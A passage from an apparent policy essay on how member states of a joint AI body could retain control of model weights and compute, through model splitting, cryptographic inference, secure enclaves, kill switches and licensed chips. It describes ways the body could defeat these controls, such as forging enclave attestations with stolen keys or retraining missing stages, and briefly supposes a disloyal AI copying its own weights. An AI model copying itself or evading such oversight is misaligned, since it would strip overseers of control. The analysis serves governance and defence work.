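(1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ

when the system assigns computers to stages at random. Take 30 stages with ten copies of each. A thief with 1% of the computers has a chance of about 3 in a billion billion, and could try for years without success. With 10% of them, his chance is about 27%, and he would almost certainly have the whole model within half an hour. A body that administers all of the machines has p = 1. It can copy every stage at the same moment, and they will fit.

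The body could also exploit its control of the inputs. If it sends the same input through the model at two different times and sees the activations at a boundary both times, it can often calculate the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical for an outsider and easy to prevent, but sending the same test question twice is routine for an organisation that runs the service.

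The method would be more useful to states if they ran their stages on their own machines, out of the body's reach. It would then protect the model in the way that periodic refreshing protects the shares of a key. A part stolen from Japan in January would not work with one stolen from Germany in March, and a state that left the project would soon have only an outdated part. The states would still have to prevent the body from learning to imitate their stages.

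The states would also lose some of their ability to oversee the model, because nobody who lacks the full weights can examine them for signs of hidden goals or a secret loyalty. Long and colleagues warn that their method hinders safety evaluations and could protect people who want to run a harmful system that nobody can inspect or take down.

### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Splitting gives each party the real weights for its own part, and its security depends on how good attackers are at retraining. Similar methods have a poor record. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) mentions severe attacks on methods that protect a model by splitting or shuffling it without cryptography, including one that recovered the weights. Two cryptographic techniques offer firmer guarantees but add far more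 overhead.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In a simple version using powers, someone who has g⁴ and g³ can multiply them to get g⁷, which adds 4 and 3 without requiring them to know either number. Fully homomorphic encryption allows multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to approximate everything a neural network does. The body could encrypt the weights with the states' joint public key and run the model on the encrypted weights. Each answer would also be encrypted, and the states would have to decrypt it together, so they would have to consent to every answer rather than just once at the start.

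The states would also need to know what they were decrypting. A dishonest body could send an encrypted piece of the weights and claim it was an answer, and the states could not tell the difference by looking at it. If they approved requests automatically, the body might extract the whole model a piece at a time.

In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of every number. Suppose a weight is 7 and two states hold the shares 11 and 13, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. The states can multiply the weight by an input of 5 without either of them learning the weight. Each state multiplies its own share by 5, which gives 55 and 65, or 4 and 14 modulo 17. These add up to 18, or 1 modulo 17, which matches the correct product, since 5 × 7 = 35 is also 1 modulo 17.

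Multiplying two numbers that are both secret is harder. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, explain the usual method, which requires a supply of random numbers a, b and c, prepared in advance, with c equal to a times b. The computers hold shares of these too. To multiply x by y, they publish x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. They can then calculate shares of the product from

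x · y = c + (x − a) · b + (y − b) · a + (x − a) · (y − b)

Each set of random numbers can be used only once, so the computers need an enormous supply. Neural network steps other than addition and multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, also take many rounds of messages.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that homomorphic encryption made each multiplication more than 1,000 times slower and multi-party computation more than 24 times slower. They ruled out both methods for training large networks and proposed splitting the model instead. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion weights.

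The technology has improved since then, but models have grown faster. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. The largest model that anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and the record has not moved since. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. Ordinary models, meanwhile, have passed a trillion. The reviewers also projected what four of the systems would take to produce one token with larger models:

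| System | Method | 7 to 13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers, with material prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds after the first token | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, combining both techniques | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
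| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. At SIGMA's projected speed, a page of about 500 tokens would take 16 hours, and at NEXUS's, nearly three months. NEXUS is faster when it handles 32 queries together, at about eight minutes per token for each query. These projections are rough, and the systems make such different assumptions that Das and colleagues found only one pair out of 1,891 they could compare directly. But the slowdown of three to five orders of magnitude is too large for these details to matter much.

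SIGMA's figures also leave out the preparation. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of prepared material, which would take 20 minutes to transfer over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on SIGMA by reorganising its most demanding steps. On a model with 7 billion weights and an input of 64 tokens, it cut the running time from 10.9 to 8.9 seconds and the prepared material from 146 to 134 gigabytes. This is useful progress, but a joint AI body would need at least a thousandfold improvement.

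Much of this research is also usually meant to let a hospital or a law firm use a model without showing its documents to the company that runs it. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, the server can read the weights but not the user's document, which is encrypted. The system took 77 minutes to process a document of 2,048 tokens with a small model. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. States would instead need to hide the weights from the organisation that runs the model, and hiding the weights as well as the document takes more computation.

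The guarantees also depend on how the participants behave. Of the 62 systems in the review, 55 are designed on the assumption that participants follow the protocol and at most try to learn more than they should. Only four are meant to withstand participants who actively cheat, as a body trying to escape its members' control would. FuseFSS also requires that the two servers not pool what they know and that a trusted party prepare the random material. If the body ran both servers, it could add the shares together.

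States might still accept the cost for a model they used for only a few important questions a year. They might also protect one small part of a model this way and run the rest normally. The A3C results suggest that a well-chosen layer can be tiny yet expensive to replace. But the body could still retrain that layer, so this compromise would have the same weakness as model splitting.

### Running the model in a secure enclave

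A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip with encrypted memory, so the computer's other software, and in principle the computer's owner, cannot read it. The chip can also prove to outsiders which program the enclave is running. With this proof, states could release a key to a particular program without giving it to the people who operate the machine.

The body would first load a program that the states had approved in advance. The chip would calculate a fingerprint of the program, then use a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign both the fingerprint and a new public key. The secret key matching that public key would never leave the enclave. Each state's computer would check the signature, check that the fingerprint matched the approved program's, and then encrypt its share of the key to the weights so that only this enclave could read it. The enclave would combine the shares,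 decrypt the weights in its protected memory and start answering questions.

Because the checks are automatic, a data centre could restart its machines without waiting for officials to meet. The approved program could block export of the weights, log how people use the model, and erase the key after a day so that the body had to request it again. It could also stop the model from accessing its own weights, which would make it harder for a disloyal AI to copy itself. These controls usually slow large language models by only a few per cent, because the chip does the same arithmetic as usual and the main extra work is encrypting what goes in and out. There is no obvious limit on model size, but a frontier model needs many chips, and all of them, along with the connections between them, have to be protected.

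The states would have to know what the approved program does. Even a small change to the program changes its fingerprint, so they would have to review every update before the body could use it. Engineers who run large models change their software often, and with AI writing the code, they could produce updates faster than nine governments could read them. A state that fell behind would have to delay the work or approve updates it did not understand.

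The body would also have to cooperate. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences for AI models offered as online services. Customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's help. Member states would have more leverage than ordinary customers, especially before the body exists, when they could insist on enclaves in the founding agreement. But they would depend on the body to keep using the enclaves.

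The most serious problem is that whoever owns the machines can physically tamper with them. Since 2025, several academic teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the enclaves of leading processor makers by attaching fairly cheap equipment to the memory. In some cases, the teams obtained the secret keys a chip uses to sign its reports. Chipmakers have generally replied that their enclaves were not designed to withstand such attacks.

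This answer is reasonable for a business that rents computers from a cloud company. The cloud company employs guards, has a reputation to protect, and gains little by attacking its own customers. In a joint AI body, the guards would work for the organisation that the states want to restrain. Its engineers could take a server apart at leisure, with the help of a very capable AI. With a stolen signing key, they could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and the states' computers would send it their shares of the key to the weights. They would have to succeed only once, because the body could then keep an unprotected copy of the weights.

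States could make this harder by keeping a register of approved chips and refusing to send shares to any others. They could also post inspectors in the data centres, or require that the machines be kept in a state that guards them itself. Without such measures, an enclave mainly protects the weights from outside hackers and from staff who have no access to the hardware.

Enclaves also require the states to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer's keys make a chip's reports believable, so the manufacturer could vouch for an enclave that didn't exist. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and a US government prepared to seize the project, as MacAskill fears, would presumably also be prepared to pressure a chipmaker.

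The methods work better together. Each state could run its own stage of the model in enclaves on its own territory, with the weights changing every 30 seconds. The body would then have to break into several countries' machines within about a minute and a half, or retrain the parts it lacked.

| Method | Who must cooperate | Overhead | Largest model tested | Assumption that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
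| Model splitting (Martic and colleagues) | Every holder of a part, each time the model runs | Small, mostly messages between the holders | About 55 million weights | The body cannot retrain or imitate the missing part quickly |
| Unextractable Protocol Models (Long and colleagues) | At least one holder of every stage, each time the model runs | 3% more time and 10% more memory on the chip | About 1 billion weights when running | The body controls only a small share of the machines |
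| Multi-party computation | All of the servers, for every token | Minutes to hours per token at 70 billion weights | 13 billion weights | The servers do not pool their shares and, in most systems, nobody cheats |
| Homomorphic encryption | Enough key-holders to decrypt each answer | About 4 hours per token at 70 billion weights, or 8 minutes in batches | 7 to 8 billion weights | The key-holders can tell an answer from a disguised piece of the weights |
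| Secure enclaves | Enough key-holders each time an enclave starts, and the chip's manufacturer | Usually a few per cent | No limit specific to the method | The body cannot physically tamper with its own machines |

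## What can states achieve by hosting the compute and switching it off?

Weights are useless without chips to run them, so states that can't keep the weights from the body might still control its machines. Their control depends on what each state can stop. In Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, the US hosts half of the compute. Suppose the eight other founders split the rest equally, at 6.25% each.

If each state can stop only the site on its own soil, a small host has little power. New Zealand could remove 6.25% of the compute, which would lengthen a 100-day training run to just under 107 days. All eight partners would have to act together to remove the half that the US can remove alone. These figures assume that the partners split their half equally, which the draft treaty does not require. It would allow one of them to host that entire half, and the other seven would then host nothing.

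If every state can stop every site, as MacAskill seems to intend, New Zealand alone can halt the project, including the half in the US. States could also get this power without switches in other countries if each site ran one stage of the model, as in Long and colleagues' scheme. The model would then work only while all nine sites were running, so any state could stop it by closing its own site. The halt would last until the body got the missing stage running somewhere else, which might take minutes if it had a copy on disk. Otherwise, it would have to retrain the stage.

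### Power, cables and chips

MacAskill does not say what a kill switch would consist of. A state could cut a site's electricity, cut its network cables or destroy its chips, and these would have different effects.

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power failure, and some have much larger off-grid supplies. Epoch AI's feasibility study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that the first stages of Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus data centres ran on hundreds of megawatts from outside the grid. A government that ordered its grid operator to disconnect such a site might not shut it down. The switch has to be between the chips and all their power sources, which puts it on the joint body's own premises.

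Whoever controls the building after a power cut can turn the power back on, but the cut also clears the chips' memory. If the only copies of the weights on disk are encrypted under a divided key, a cut of a few minutes could be as effective as a permanent one, because the machines can't reload the model until enough key-holders agree.

Network cables are easier to reach, because they leave the site and cross the host's territory. Cutting them removes the site from any joint training run, shuts out remote users and prevents an AI inside from sending its weights elsewhere. However, a site with a complete copy of the model can still run it for the people in the building.

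Destroying the chips is the only one of these measures that nobody can reverse, and it is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the servers for a ten-gigawatt cluster cost about $150 billion, so a 6.25% share would cost more than $9 billion.

If the sites accept no outside signals, for the security reasons Hastings-Woodhouse gives, someone also has to be on site to operate each switch. Giving every founder a switch at every site would then require eight foreign officers at each of nine sites, or 72 posts staffed day and night. The officers would work among the body's guards, in a building its engineers maintain. An engineer could rewire a circuit breaker without their noticing, so they would have to test the switches regularly by shutting the site down.

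The host state could also expel or arrest the officers. Its police and soldiers are nearby, so it can take over the machines as easily as it can stop them. If the US seized the half of the chips on its territory, those chips would keep running even if the partners closed every site of their own. A smaller host could also seize a complete model if its site held one, however few of the chips were there.

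Belfield would avoid part of this problem by putting the training clusters in the US, where the American security services would protect them. He argues that spreading them over several countries would weaken information security, complicate monitoring and make it harder to convince rivals that no secret training run was under way. Under his plan, the allies' main way to exert pressure would be to withdraw from the partnership. He also suggests the project might send finished weights to licensed organisations in member countries to run locally. Having a local copy would not let a country stop anyone else from using theirs.

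### Training one model in several countries

Belfield also expected a cluster spread over several countries to be less efficient and cost more. He cited a 2022 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. Research from 2025 and 2026 is more encouraging, at least for some ways of dividing the work.

According to *Agora* (2026), conventional training is usually assumed to need delays of no more than a few millionths of a second between chips and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second. No cable between continents can meet the delay requirement, because light takes five millionths of a second to travel each kilometre of optical fibre.

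Developers can relax this requirement with data parallelism. Each site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training text. The sites then combine the adjustments they calculated, update their copies and start the next batch. Each site needs fast internal connections, but the sites communicate with each other only once per batch. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on connected data centres, although Epoch AI reports that these were nearby buildings. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia has tested the method on a model with 340 billion weights, using data centres 1,000 km apart.

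Epoch AI worked out what a much larger run would need, using a hypothetical ten-gigawatt cluster of 23 sites in the eastern US, linked by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites range from 300 to 800 megawatts, so a 6.25% share, or 625 megawatts, would be a larger than average site but within that range. The cluster would train a model of 72 trillion weights in about 100 days. Each batch would take about five seconds, and to make the run at most 5% longer than at a single site, the sites would have to combine their results within a quarter of a second. That requires six petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 15 times the 400 terabits per second that a Microsoft executive, quoted in *multicluster training*, claims for the company's network between AI data centres. Yet the links would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

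The estimate is for cables on land in one country. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, so each ocean crossing would need 30 such cables. A ring through the capitals of all nine founders is over 40,000 km long even in straight lines, and a signal would take about 200 milliseconds to go round it. That would leave only 50 milliseconds to send the data, which raises the number of cables per crossing to about 120.

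The sites can avoid this by combining their results less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The system divides the weights into 24 pieces. At each step, the sites send their versions of one piece to a central coordinator, which merges them and sends the result back, so each piece is merged once every 24 steps. The sites keep training while the data is in transit.

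The team calculated that a model of 5 billion weights, trained across eight sites in steps of five seconds, would need 0.17 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism would need 40 gigabits per second. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, Epoch AI's model of 72 trillion weights would need about 2.4 terabits per second. One transatlantic cable would be enough even if the true figure were ten times higher.

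The Google team also trained a model of 12 billion weights at sites in four regions of the US. Training ran at about the speed of a single site, while ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained with the team's method scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. With an earlier version of the method, however, going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A group of rich states could probably afford enough extra compute to make up for that, but nobody has published a test of the new method at anything near frontier size.

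Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, is even easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating the attempts, and a site can generate them with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines or groups of machines contributed over the internet.

Giving each site a different stage is harder, because activations have to travel between sites for every piece of text. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that slow links can make such training take up to 24 times as long as it would within one cluster. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested a way to reduce these delays, but on only 64 chips in three data centres. Chips in a larger model spend a somewhat smaller share of their time waiting, because doubling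 the width of the model's layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them.

Distance would also slow the finished model. It produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every stage before the next can begin. If each trip around the nine founders took 200 milliseconds, no conversation could go faster than five tokens per second, and a page of 500 tokens would take at least 100 seconds. The sites could handle many conversations at once, so the chips wouldn't have to sit idle. People might tolerate the wait, but it would seriously handicap AI systems that work through long tasks on their own.

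Dividing compute among countries therefore looks practical, but the easiest method, data parallelism, gives each host little leverage over the body. It puts a complete copy of the model at every site, so the training run can continue without any one of them. If each site instead holds a different stage of the model, the body needs all of its hosts, but training and using the model are both slower.

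### Running the finished model

Training needs a large cluster for months, but even a small part of that cluster can run the finished model. Epoch AI's figures show how small. Its cluster can perform 2 × 10²² operations per second and does useful work at 30% of that rate. Of the model's 72 trillion weights, only 4 trillion take part in producing any one token, and each of these requires about two operations. Running the model on the whole cluster would therefore give

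0.3 × 2 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 4 × 10¹²) = 750 million tokens per second

A 6.25% share would produce about 47 million tokens per second. If a copy working on its own task produces 50 tokens per second, one small host could run more than 900,000 copies at once. This is an upper bound, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and their useful rate may be well below 30%. At a tenth of the calculated speed, the host could still run more than 90,000.

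The training run takes 5 × 10²⁸ operations, enough to run one copy of the model at 50 tokens per second for about four million years. The minimum hardware needed to run the model is about six of the cluster's 51,000 servers, which can hold it in memory at one byte per weight. Those six servers would together draw a little over one megawatt.

If eight partners closed their sites during training, the run would take twice as long. Closing the same sites after training would still leave the American half of the compute able to run millions of copies of the model. To stop the body from using its model, the states would have to know where all the compute was and shut down almost all of it.

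States would still have some leverage, because the body would need the large cluster again to train its next model, and losing sites would reduce what it could sell to customers. Both matter to a body that wants to grow or needs the income, but less to leaders who already have a model good enough for their plans, which might include buying or building other compute.

### Spare capacity

Any large cluster needs spare capacity because its parts fail constantly. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year on average. A conventional run that could shrink and regrow around failures did useful work 58% of the time, while a run divided into eight independent groups did so 88% of the time. The coordinator leaves any missing group out of the merge and continues, even if only one group reports. The software would handle a government closing a site the same way it would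 handle a power failure there.

New sites can also join mid-run by copying the current model from another site. In one of the team's experiments, a run had four times as many groups for half of its computation and finished in 62% of the original time. A body that lost a host could fill the gap this way if it found chips elsewhere. One benefit for the states is that their officers could test a kill switch at one site without stopping the whole run.

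Spare copies would be even more tempting if each site ran its own stage. If each of the nine sites worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all nine would be working only 91% of the time, and the model would be down for about a month every year. If each site also kept a spare copy of its neighbour's stage, ready to run, the model would be down for about eight hours a year. The members are paying for the machines and would find it hard to refuse this improvement. But no state could then halt the model without the cooperation of the one other state that had a copy of its stage.

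Long and colleagues face the same trade-off. They keep several replicas of every stage so that the model survives when participants leave, but more replicas weaken their protection against theft.

States could soften the trade-off by encrypting the spare stages under a divided key. After an accident, the key-holders would release the spare, and the model would be down only until they did. If a state deliberately closed its site, the model would stay down unless enough key-holders chose to overrule that state. The spares would have to stay encrypted between emergencies, and the states would need new ones whenever the body updated the model.

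### Chips that the states own

In Finnveden's variant, each founder may destroy its own chips, so a state's leverage depends on the chips it owns rather than the chips it hosts. The chips could all be in one country. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) mentions a hypothetical case like this, in which several parties contribute compute at one location.

Ownership gives the state a clear legal right to withdraw its chips, and if one government makes a mistake, the project loses only that government's share. This may be why MacAskill thinks the US would find the variant easier to accept. But if Japan's chips were in Texas, Japan could not use that right to switch them off without a working device there and an officer whom the Americans had not yet removed. If the chips were in Japan, ownership would add little to the physical control that Japan already had as host.

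The partners' leverage also depends on the size of their shares, which MacAskill does not specify for this variant. If ownership followed equity, the eight partners would together own 15% of the chips, less than 2% each, which would give them less leverage than hosting 6.25%. With equal shares, they would own eight ninths of the chips, including most of those on American soil. If they destroyed all of these after a seizure, the US would have only its own ninth. Training another model of the same size would then take nine times as long, about two and a half years instead of 100 days. But on Epoch AI's figures, the US could still use its ninth to run up to about 1.7 million copies of the model it had seized.

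## How would chips that need periodic authorization work?

A kill switch has to get a signal to the equipment it stops, and a host can block the signal by expelling the officer on site or cutting the cable. Chips moved to a secret location are even harder to reach. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal can reliably turn off a chip that is physically shielded and has no internet connection.

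A dead-man's switch stops equipment unless someone keeps authorizing it to run, so it doesn't need a shutdown signal. Each chip would run for a limited time, or perform a limited number of operations, and then need a new operating licence. Anyone who shielded the chip or expelled the foreign officers would only block the next licence, and the chip would stop when its current one ran out.

This would help against the seizure that worries MacAskill. If every chip needed licences from several states, any chips that the US seized would stop working when their last licences ran out. The states could divide the signing key among themselves with the threshold methods described earlier, so that no government could issue licences alone.

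### An off-switch throughout the chip

Petrie's design, from September 2025, puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Every block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random one-time number, and the chip's owner sends this number to the authorizer. To let the chip run, the authorizer signs the number with a private key, which creates a licence. The owner feeds the licence to the block, which checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid and the number matches, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the circuit stops until another licence arrives.

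The one-time number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so repeats are practically impossible. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use 3.65 trillion numbers, and the chance that the next one matches any of them is about 1 in 10²⁶. The public key lets a block check a licence but not create one, so a thief who took the chip apart would not find the key needed to forge licences.

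Each block also does a simple task that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. Petrie observes that an attacker normally needs to succeed only once. With thousands of independent blocks, the attacker has to succeed thousands of times on every chip.

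The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so each block would need roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip so that no single flaw unlocks it. One kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy, and each licence has to reveal 50 bits that the block picks at random. With monthly licences and some extra for restarts, five years of use would reveal at most half of the bits. A forger who knew those bits would still have to guess about 25 of the 50, which would take around a year at one attempt per second. This kind of block suits a group of states less well, because whoever issues its licences needs a copy of the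 stored bits.

All of this is a design on paper. Its stated main adversary is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as the more ambitious case. A joint AI body would be closer to that state, since it would have the chips, skilled engineers and capable AI to help them. It might also need to unlock far fewer chips, because on Epoch AI's figures, six of a large cluster's 51,000 servers could run the finished model. Even if every chip were slow and expensive to unlock, the body might manage to unlock six servers, although it couldn't use the rest of the cluster to train a successor.

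### Licences for chips already in use

An earlier proposal, from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), needs no new hardware. It would add licensing by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in code that controls its basic functions. Each licence would be a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Before starting work, the chip would check the signature, confirm that the serial number is higher than any it has used before and record the number in permanent memory. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at two billion cycles per second just under six days.

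Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the main features this needs. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can block a return to older versions, which would not require a license. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. In the best case, chips could have the update within a year.

This design is much less secure than the later one because its security depends entirely on a few components. An attacker who defeats the firmware check can replace the licensing code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a well-timed electrical disturbance can make some chips accept firmware they should reject.

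The manufacturer can also replace the licensing code, since the chip accepts any firmware with the manufacturer's signature. An American regulator that trusts Nvidia may not mind. But if Japan and Germany withheld their signatures, the US government could press Nvidia to sign an update that let the chips run without those countries' approval.

Permanent memory also limits how many licences a chip can use. Petrie guesses that chips may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits left for recording used licences. If a chip had 100 bits, used one per licence and stayed in service for five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. A chip could instead require authorization every time it starts, but this makes the system more complicated.

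### A second processor to enforce the rules

Both of Petrie's designs either let a chip run or stop it. In a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a device that could permit some uses of a chip and block others. It has a guarantee processor, which checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the AI chip from tampering. In the version they favour, data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into and out of the AI chip, so it can cut them off.

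The rules are software, so the states could change them on chips already in use. A guarantee processor would accept a new version only if enough of the listed signers had approved it. The body might decline to install a stricter version, so each licence would state the oldest version the chip may run. If the body skipped an update, its chips would stop when their current licences ran out.

The states could then, for example, let the body run an approved model but not train a new one. This would be easier to use than a switch that stops everything. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) objects that a full shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same machines, and proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees instead. An expired licence could also slow a chip down rather than stop it, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026)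 suggests. Governments might agree to a slowdown more readily than a shutdown, but a body with millions of running copies could still do a lot at a tenth of the speed.

A guarantee processor also has to determine what a cluster is doing, which is harder than checking a signature. One chip's share of a forbidden training run looks like ordinary multiplication, so the processors would have to combine their records to detect the run. Petrie and Aarne say the most promising way to do this still needs significant research.

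The enclosure is hard to build for different reasons. Seals that reveal tampering may deter a body that wants to appear honest. If the body is willing to break the rules openly, the enclosure has to destroy the chip before anyone can get past the guarantee processor. For instance, battery-backed sensors in the wall could trigger a surge of voltage. But the wall also has to let out heat, and a single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Technicians also need to repair the machines. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, many of them from hardware faults. Manufacturers could seal spare chips inside each enclosure, but then an attacker would get more chips from each enclosure he opened.

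Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though nobody outside government knows what this would cost per chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the enclosure with Petrie's scattered blocks. The enclosure is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The blocks have no common barrier, but an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them.

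### Readiness and legislation in late 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering, which covers both of these designs, as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but measuring power doesn't stop a chip from working.

Published estimates suggest the hardware would take years, but they are uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, that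 process would end between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Adding the device to existing machines might take two to four years if integration proves easy.

The US Congress and Nvidia have meanwhile worked on the narrower problem of finding out whether exported chips have ended up in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some means of detecting this. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not force chipmakers to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which periodic inspections of a customer's site could be enough. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

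Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed. The act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

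Nvidia already offers a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which data centre operators install on their own servers. It uses chips' operating data and network delays to estimate their location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software cannot disable a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs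 are running worldwide*, explains that Nvidia wanted to head off concerns about back doors and kill switches.

None of this gives a joint body's members a licence they could withhold. The act also concerns chips sent abroad, so it would not cover the machines that Intelsat for AGI keeps in the US, which are half of its total. Some proposals for export enforcement do include permissions that expire. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips might regularly need new signatures to keep working, and presents this as an imperfect way to reduce smuggling. But if an American agency were the only signer, the other founders would depend on the US to keep even the chips on their own soil running.

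Several states could share control of the same hardware if authorization depended on their signatures. Petrie (2024) mentions that a chip might require signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of an approved list. A firmware update could change that list. But with Petrie's security blocks, the states would have to agree on the arrangement before manufacture, because the public keys are part of the circuit.

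### Signing keys, factories and older chips

If the body stole the private signing key, it could issue itself unlimited licences. Dividing the key among states makes this harder, and the states could refresh their shares without changing the public key in the chips. But if the body obtained the whole private key, the states could not replace the matching public key in chips that already contain it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all.

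If the states or an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently once their licences expired. The states would therefore want backups in several countries, although each backup would be another copy for the body to steal.

The states also have to trust whoever designs and makes the chips. A hidden flaw could let the body run without licences, or let one government shut down chips that the others had approved. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. MacAskill's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so the founders would have to get access to a factory outside their membership or build their own.

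Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose close supervision of production. Representatives of each major bloc would watch the factories, outside laboratories would test every guarantee processor, and inspectors would examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sampling would include at least one of them with a probability of

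1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 100 altered devices, the probability falls to under 10%. The inspection therefore works best against large-scale cheating, but a body needs only a small number of chips to run a finished model.

Two blocs that distrust each other could each make their own guarantee processor. The chip would contain both and lock whenever their outputs disagreed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching back door in the other. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, including both processors raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost.

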